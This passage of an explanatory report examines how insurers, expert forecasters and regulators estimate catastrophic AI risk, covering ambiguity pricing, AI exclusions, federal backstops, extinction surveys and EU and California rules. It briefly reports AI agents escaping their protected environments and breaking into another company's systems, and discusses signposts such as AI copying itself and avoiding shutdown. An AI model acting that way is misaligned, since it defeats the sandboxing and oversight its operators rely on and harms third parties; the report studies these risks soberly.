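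An insurer that cared only about average profit would have no reason to charge more when experts disagree about a probability. Suppose one expert gives a loss a 10 percent chance, another gives it 30 percent, and the insurer trusts them equally. The expected loss is the same as for a known chance of 20 percent. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that insurers add a margin because they want to keep the chance of insolvency below a limit, and because managers cannot spread the risk to their careers across many companies, as shareholders can with their investments. An underwriter may also add a margin without realizing that the actuary has already done so. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each added 25 percent in turn, the price would nearly double.

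Some extra charge is also mathematically justified, because an insurer that misjudges the probability misjudges it for every policy at once. Suppose the 1,000 companies' faults are independent, but the chance of each is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percent. The insurer must now prepare for 25 claims instead of 19, which raises the capital charge from $720 to $1,200. That adds about 4 percent to the premium. The actuary added 25 percent, and so was probably also responding to something other than the cost of capital.

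Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, found the same aversion to ambiguity when they asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. In a later American experiment, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, insurers tended to charge more for flood and hurricane risks when experts gave conflicting figures than when they agreed on a range. EPA made its case on fine particles more persuasive by publishing twelve experts' separate answers, but an insurer shown such answers might have charged more.

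### Simulated hurricanes and their auditors

Before 1992, insurers based hurricane premiums largely on claims from recent decades, when few severe storms had hit Florida. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew caused about $15 billion in insured losses and put several insurers out of business. Insurers then turned to catastrophe models, which a few firms had begun to sell in the 1980s. These models simulate thousands of years of storms, calculate the wind at each insured building, and estimate the resulting damage and claims. Kousky's *Revised Risk Assessments and the Insurance Industry* finds that disasters are more likely to change insurers' estimates when the distribution of losses is unknown or changing.

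Insurers could use the models to justify large price increases, but the models belonged to private companies and homeowners could not check them. In 1995 Florida created the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to examine them. Specialists in meteorology, engineering, statistics, actuarial science and computing visit the modeling company, inspect its code and compare its results with past storms. The company can show these auditors its trade secrets without revealing them to competitors. An insurer that wants to justify home insurance rates with a model must use one the commission has accepted.

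After the destructive hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, Risk Management Solutions, a leading modeling company, consulted four hurricane scientists about the next five years and raised its estimates of annual losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast by about 40 percent. Florida's audit standards relied on the long-run record, so insurers could not use these short-term estimates to justify homeowners' rates. Reinsurers could use them, and reinsurance prices rose. No hurricane hit Florida in the five years that followed. This shows why a regulator might hesitate to let insurers raise premiums based on four people's judgment, although it does not prove the scientists wrong.

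The commission's method depends on historical data that don't exist for a new technology. Auditors can compare a hurricane model's results with records of more than a century of storms and with claims from many thousands of damaged buildings. They could inspect the code of an AI catastrophe model just as closely, but would have no such records to check its results against.

### Limits and exclusions

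An insurer without a reliable probability can still limit how much it could lose. Lloyd's of London, a market of separate insurers called syndicates, requires each syndicate to estimate its losses in a fixed list of disasters, such as a major hurricane in Miami. Lloyd's uses the estimates to check that no single event would cost a syndicate too much. In the software example, an insurer that could afford to lose $100 million would sell 100 policies instead of 1,000, however likely or unlikely the shared fault was.

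An insurer needs to know which of its customers a single event could hit. For AI, it would have to find out which customers rely on the same model, and underwriters seldom ask. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CSIS, quotes a survey of the Lloyd's market which found that "little data on AI usage is currently collected".

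Exclusion is simpler, because the insurer states that the policy does not cover the risk. Property insurers paid some businesses for income lost to the SARS outbreak of 2003. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published an exclusion for losses due to viruses and bacteria. Many businesses learned of the exclusion only when Covid-19 closed them. Their insurers avoided claims from many policyholders at once, and the businesses and the governments that rescued them bore the losses.

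### Pools and government backstops

A government can also provide a backstop, which is an agreement to pay losses above a certain level. In 1957, American insurers were willing to pool $60 million of liability cover for each nuclear reactor, but the Atomic Energy Commission estimated in a study that year that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million, so victims of the worst accident might have received about a twelfth of their losses.

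Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge that all reactor owners must pay if one of them has a very costly accident. This gives every owner a financial interest in the others' safety. The accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious test of the arrangement, cost the insurers about $71 million.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and regulators in most states allowed insurers to exclude it. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer terrorism coverage again. In return, the federal government promised to pay most of an insurer's losses above a deductible if officials certified an attack as terrorism. The program paid no claims in its first two decades. The act reduced the amount that private insurers could lose, which made the probability of an attack less important to them, and it did not require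 anyone to agree on that probability.

A backstop can also hide the cost of a risk. In the early 1990s few American insurers would cover leaks from underground fuel tanks, so states set up their own funds. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that the funds charged about a tenth of the commercial price, with taxes on gasoline distributors helping to pay for the rest. Because cover was so cheap, owners had less reason to replace rusting tanks.

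### Pandemic cover with few buyers

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to provide money for poor countries if a pandemic struck. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. They could price the bonds because a modeling company had used simulated outbreaks to calculate the chance of such a loss. Investors offered to buy more bonds than the bank was selling. But Germany and Japan paid for the cover, so the sale did not show that the countries at risk would have bought it themselves.

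The payout conditions had to be precise enough for investors to verify, which made the cover less useful. An Ebola epidemic killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For Covid-19, the bonds and related contracts paid about $196 million in April 2020, after more than 130,000 people had died. The bank dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

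In 2018 the insurance broker Marsh and the reinsurer Munich Re began to offer businesses a policy against income lost in an epidemic, using simulations from the company Metabiota. Almost nobody bought it before Covid-19. The Wimbledon tennis tournament did have pandemic cover, reportedly bought for about £1.5 million a year since SARS, and collected more than £100 million when it canceled in 2020.

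A market exists only if the lowest price an insurer will accept is below the highest price a customer will pay. According to *Insurability of pandemic risks*, the insurer's price is high because a pandemic strikes many policyholders at once and tends to drive down the financial markets in which the insurer has invested its capital. Metabiota's simulations gave the insurer a probability, but they could not change either fact or make a company that had never closed for an epidemic willing to spend part of its budget on insurance against one.

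### AI exclusions

Most business policies written before generative AI do not mention it, so they generally cover losses it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), cited by CSIS, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced.

Since January 2026, insurers have had the option of using new ISO wording to exclude AI harms from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures other people or damages their property. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, such as defamation, arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley's own wording for other kinds of policy is broader and excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer using that wording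 could refuse a claim merely because the plaintiff accused the customer of using AI.

More than 60 insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80 percent of the requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. The filings are therefore better evidence of how worried insurers are than of how many businesses have lost cover.

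The same caution applies to a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, which compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. An exclusion in one policy doesn't necessarily leave a business uninsured, because the business needs only one policy to cover the loss. Insurance for employment disputes, for example, is not meant to pay for a broken machine. The more serious gaps are the few risks that no policy in the table covers.

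Insurers cite missing data as much as danger when they refuse a risk. The Geneva Association judged generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three, including the requirements that the maximum loss be limited and that the insurer be able to learn what the customer knows. Past losses offer little guidance on price, because their average depends almost entirely on how many of the largest cases it includes. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars because of its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit.

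ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Even policies without such an exclusion may not cover this kind of attack. CSIS reports that security officers have been advised to check how their policies define a "user", because an agent acting on its own may not count as one.

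### Specialist AI insurance

Several companies now sell AI cover as a separate policy. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if a particular AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Its underwriters can price this because they can test the system many times and count the errors. Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates, sells up to $25 million of cover for AI mistakes and regulatory violations, and AIUC sells up to $50 million. According to PYMNTS, cover across the market ranges from $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

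The companies that develop the most advanced models need far more cover. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one settlement. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", which is the kind of risk in the second column of the earlier table.

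Some developers have considered forming a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set money aside, but unless it buys reinsurance, the parent still bears the loss. Developers also use contracts to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months of fees, with an exception for some copyright claims.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should make good safety practices a condition of cover instead of excluding AI. Its model is cyber insurance, where customers answer long questionnaires about their security. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied that market, concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had mostly failed to improve security. The insurers competed on price, enforced their requirements unevenly and seldom verified what customers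 told them. To avoid repeating this failure with AI, insurers would need better ways to inspect AI systems and would have to share data on incidents.

### Anthropic's filing and a federal backstop

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the registration statement that American law requires before a public share sale. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also said that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI-related incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

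The nonprofits suing to freeze AI development cite the amended filing of November 10 in their complaint. Irreplaceable Education Fund presents it as an admission that the possible harm is too large for all insurers combined. Anthropic did tell investors this, but it also cited insurers' lack of expertise, which could exist even if the risk were small. Companies also have a legal reason to list every serious risk, since investors may sue over an omission. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic cannot count on insurance after a catastrophe, but it gives no probability of one.

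According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), the filing also discloses that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement and that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, introduced in stages, for AI losses that are too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover. As in the federal terrorism insurance program, the government would pay only for certified events, and only for losses above an amount that insurers bear themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

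Either plan would be harder to run than Price-Anderson. The United States has about 100 commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while thousands of businesses may use a single AI model. Officials would have to decide whether their separate losses came from one fault, and how to divide the cost between the developer and its customers. A backstop could also encourage recklessness if developers paid too little for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether the leading AI companies are already too big to fail, in which case they might expect a rescue without paying for it.

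### What a refusal reveals about the risk

A high premium does not necessarily mean a high probability of a claim. Each company had a 1 percent chance of a claim, but someone who saw the $91,200 premium and assumed that the faults were independent would conclude that the chance was almost 9 percent. A refusal is even harder to interpret, because it gives no number.

An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is not a consistent sign that the risk is high. Insurers avoided underground fuel tanks because they did not know the risk, which was high. EPA estimated that at least a quarter of the tanks were leaking. Insurers also refused to cover terrorism after 2001, but the federal backstop then went two decades without paying a claim. Willingness to insure can mislead too. California's insurers had made money on earthquake cover for years before the 1994 Northridge earthquake, which cost them more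 than all the earthquake premiums they had collected in the state over the previous decades.

The AI exclusions are therefore weak evidence of a high chance of catastrophe. Correlation and ambiguity are enough to explain them, and insurers give both as reasons. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, writing about models withheld from the public, warned that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The exclusions also don't support the view that the risk is low, since an insurer that could prove it was negligible would have a profitable product to sell.

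Differences between prices could be more informative. If an insurer inspected two AI systems with similar customers and coverage limits and charged twice as much for one, the charges for capital and ambiguity would partly cancel out in the comparison. Most of the difference might then reflect what the inspectors found. The insurer would also lose its own money if it was wrong, which gives it a reason to be careful that an outside expert may lack.

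That reason applies only to losses the insurer would have to pay. An insurer that sells $50 million of cover loses the same $50 million whether an accident costs $60 million or $60 billion, so its price is almost no evidence of how likely the larger accident is. The insurer would pay nothing for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

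## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe and the dispute over using them

No insurer would pay a claim after human extinction, so insurance prices don't reflect its probability. The estimates quoted in AI policy debates come mostly from surveys of AI researchers and from panels of forecasters.

### Surveys and panels

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, carried out the best-known survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. About half, 1,321, gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16 percent because a minority gave very high answers.

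A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either specialists in a particular danger or superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. They exchanged arguments for four months and could earn money by persuading others. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views.

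For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method in late 2025 to question 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or copying itself. It fell to 12 percent when the experts assumed practical, affordable precautions.

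The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month or so. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Without either assumption, the experts' estimates were 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

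| Source and group | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| Karger and colleagues, AI specialists | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
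| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's threshold was one million deaths or a large financial loss. But the Delphi panel also seems to have been more worried than the LEAP experts. The LEAP experts who gave the smaller event in the last row a 62 percent chance by 2050 put the chance of it happening by 2031, if it happened at all, at one in four. Together these imply a chance of about 16 percent by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance than that to at least four of its 24 risks, each considered separately, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of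 50. However, it also counted political harms that LEAP's question left out.

### How wording and selection change the answers

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median rose from 5 percent to 10 percent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause these outcomes, so its probability cannot be higher than that of all the ways combined. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. A third version asked only about the next 100 years, and its median was 5 percent, the same as for the first version, which had no deadline.

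The format of the answer can affect estimates far more. When the tournament's organizers asked a sample of college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the organizers first showed the graduates examples of low probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was one in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. Experts may be less easily swayed because many already had an opinion, but nobody has run the same test on them.

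Readers can also misinterpret the results of a question that respondents understood. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85 percent. If a single event would set off all 18, the chance would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first LEAP report after readers pointed out a similar problem with how it had presented a question about what panelists would later believe.

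Who is asked can matter as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard debate gave a median answer of around 50 percent to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which may have raised the median, but the question was also worded slightly differently and asked two years after the survey.

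Members of expert panels also select themselves, though less visibly. Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. The Delphi study got responses from 20 percent of the experts whose invitations it tracked, and other participants nominated themselves. Participants rated only risks in their own fields, which they may have entered because those risks worried them. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, according to the tournament's full report, about 42 percent of its experts but only 9 percent of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement. Many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

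Fifty-one percent of the tournament's experts also dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Drop-out can shift the median forecast even if no one changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 60 put a risk below 1 percent and 40 put it above 5 percent. If 40 of the first group and ten of the second leave, the median rises from below 1 percent to above 5 percent. The Delphi study kept 79 percent of its participants through all three rounds, so who joined is a bigger concern there than who dropped out.

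### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by then, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across that contest and three standard tests of AI systems, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent.

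The specialists' advantage did not extend to the whole set of questions, on which they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or that trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

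The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. A regulator therefore cannot use these results to choose between the specialists' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The test had only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so it could have missed a modest relationship.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast from LEAP's experts was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a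 human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. The testing organization METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

The AI Impacts respondents thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

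These errors concern the speed of progress, and someone can be right about that and wrong about the danger. But the forecasters' estimates of the danger depended on speed. LEAP's median expert gave a global catastrophe a 1 percent chance by 2050 if progress was slow and 5 percent if it was rapid. Experts who learn that they have underestimated progress should therefore raise their estimate of the risk, unless they also decide that rapid progress is less dangerous than they thought.

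AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to unusual ones. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a website that tracks AI models' estimates of catastrophic risks.

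However, agreement among AI models is weak evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers surveyed. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Much of the models' agreement may come from training on the same published estimates, in which case treating it as separate evidence would count the human surveys twice.

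### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from openly releasing their AI models, for example, would owe those companies an explanation of the probability behind its decision. They consider three ways a forecaster could explain such a probability, and reject all three.

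A forecaster could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, but some critics find no suitable reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. The critics argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

One reply is that suitability is a matter of degree, as the critics themselves accept. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to organize the tournament, has argued that even events that look unique belong to broader classes. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro, forecasters could treat this as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Forecasters can therefore always find a class, but they may not agree on which one to use. In a later study by the tournament's organizers, people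 worried about AI started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out other large mammals, while skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Both comparisons are sensible, but they lead to very different probabilities.

A forecaster could instead derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate from nuclear test data how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable theory exists for AI, because the risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it.

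This premise is correct about the overall probability. But nuclear engineers had no complete theory of meltdowns either, and their fault trees helped them find weak points and compare designs even when the overall estimate was unreliable. LEAP's estimates for slow and rapid progress are still judgments, but they are a small step toward this kind of analysis because they show how much of the experts' concern depends on the assumed pace of progress.

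Finally, a forecaster could offer a good record in place of an explanation. The objection is that no realistic record would be long enough to reveal a habit of exaggerating rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the two differ on only one forecast in 100, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the accurate forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

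Those totals are so large because nearly all the test questions are about fairly likely events. A tester who asks only about rare events needs far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance and none occurs, the tester can reject that figure at the usual 5 percent level, by the rule of three. A few hundred short-term questions about unusual accidents could therefore expose a forecaster who habitually says 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million. Such a test would not show whether skill at forecasting accidents carries over to forecasting extinction, and the tournament's results so far give no reason to assume it does.

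Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear for humanity's survival are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates, because one common rule imposes an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters with only a vague idea of the risk will therefore choose the upper end of their range.

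In theory, though, people score best under the rule by giving the average of the probabilities they consider plausible, as a note to the essay acknowledges. Someone who thinks one in a million and 1 percent equally plausible should answer 0.5 percent. That figure is close to the upper end, but it is also the right one for calculating expected loss. The essay leaves aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that those who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof.

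The most disputed step is drawing policy conclusions from the unreliability of the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development and should choose policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented below their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. On this reader's view, governments should also ask whether their policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

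A decision not to act also assumes something about the probability. In the simple model of the two errors, a government that rejects a measure costing a thousandth as much as the catastrophe it would prevent is acting as if the probability were below about 0.1 percent. The specialists' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are both above that threshold, so their disagreement would not affect the decision. The disagreement would matter for a measure costing a fiftieth as much as the catastrophe, because the threshold would then be about 2 percent, which lies between the two forecasts. The forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding on cheap precautions than on costly ones such as a freeze on development, the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor chiefly oppose.

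This reply assumes the measure would work. Another reader noted that a government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, which an overall probability of doom does not show. An analyst can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

Defenders of forecasting also value numbers because they show where people disagree. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, has said that policy disputes are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that officials turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Lina Khan bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Without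 the number, though, nobody would have learned how high a risk she considered compatible with optimism.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now describe AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving rapidly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would produce superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 advice, because a society that can withstand cyberattacks and other shocks is better off at almost any probability of catastrophe.

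### Agreed signposts

People who disagree about a probability may still agree on what would change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Molly Hickman and colleagues tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were worried about AI and 11, mostly superforecasters, were skeptical of the risk. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for signposts, which are events checkable by 2030 that would change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

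The discussions hardly narrowed the gap. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public. Lack of effort or understanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

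One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical skeptic's forecast and a typical worried participant's from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

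The expected change is small partly because people cannot expect evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction. In an example from the study, a person puts the risk at 25 percent and gives a signpost a 20 percent chance of appearing. She would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent if it appeared and raise it to 29.7 percent if it did not. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two new estimates average 25 percent, the same as her original estimate. She may learn a great deal, but neither she nor her opponents know in advance which way her estimate will move.

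A signpost also does little to settle a dispute if both sides expect it but interpret it differently. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work, and the worried group gave 88 percent. They disagreed more about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

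The study identified what evidence each side would accept. Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The worried group would be reassured if years of progress passed without dangerous abilities appearing. These findings are useful to anyone deciding which tests to fund. However, the participants were few, and the worried ones were recruited through the study's funder and the effective altruism community.

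Most of the signposts will resolve in 2030, so nobody yet knows whether people will revise their estimates as they said they would. Disputes over wording could also let them avoid revising. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their protected environments in July 2026 and broke into another company's computers, a worried participant could have called it the demonstration that skeptics had asked for. A skeptic could have answered that the signpost covered only an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

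## From AI tests and incidents to an estimate of harm

The European Union and California now require companies that build the most advanced AI models to assess how those models might cause a disaster. Neither specifies how to calculate the probability of such a disaster, so developers must choose a method and apply it to evidence from tests, trials and incidents.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs it agrees to write scenarios for each serious risk, model how they would unfold, and estimate "the probability and severity of harm". The company may release a model only if it finds the risks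 acceptable after allowing a safety margin for mistakes in its assessment.

Under the code, the estimate can be a rating instead of a number, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. The code also calls for "state-of-the-art" risk modeling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is.

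Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Following the code of practice helps a company's case but does not prove that it has obeyed the law.

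California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

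- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition sets the size of the harm but not the probability at which a risk becomes "material". It also leaves out harm that adds up across separate incidents. If a model helped criminals steal $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in separate attacks, the losses would total $2 billion without meeting the definition.

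SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and to summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore comply without stating a probability.

### From scenarios to an estimated loss

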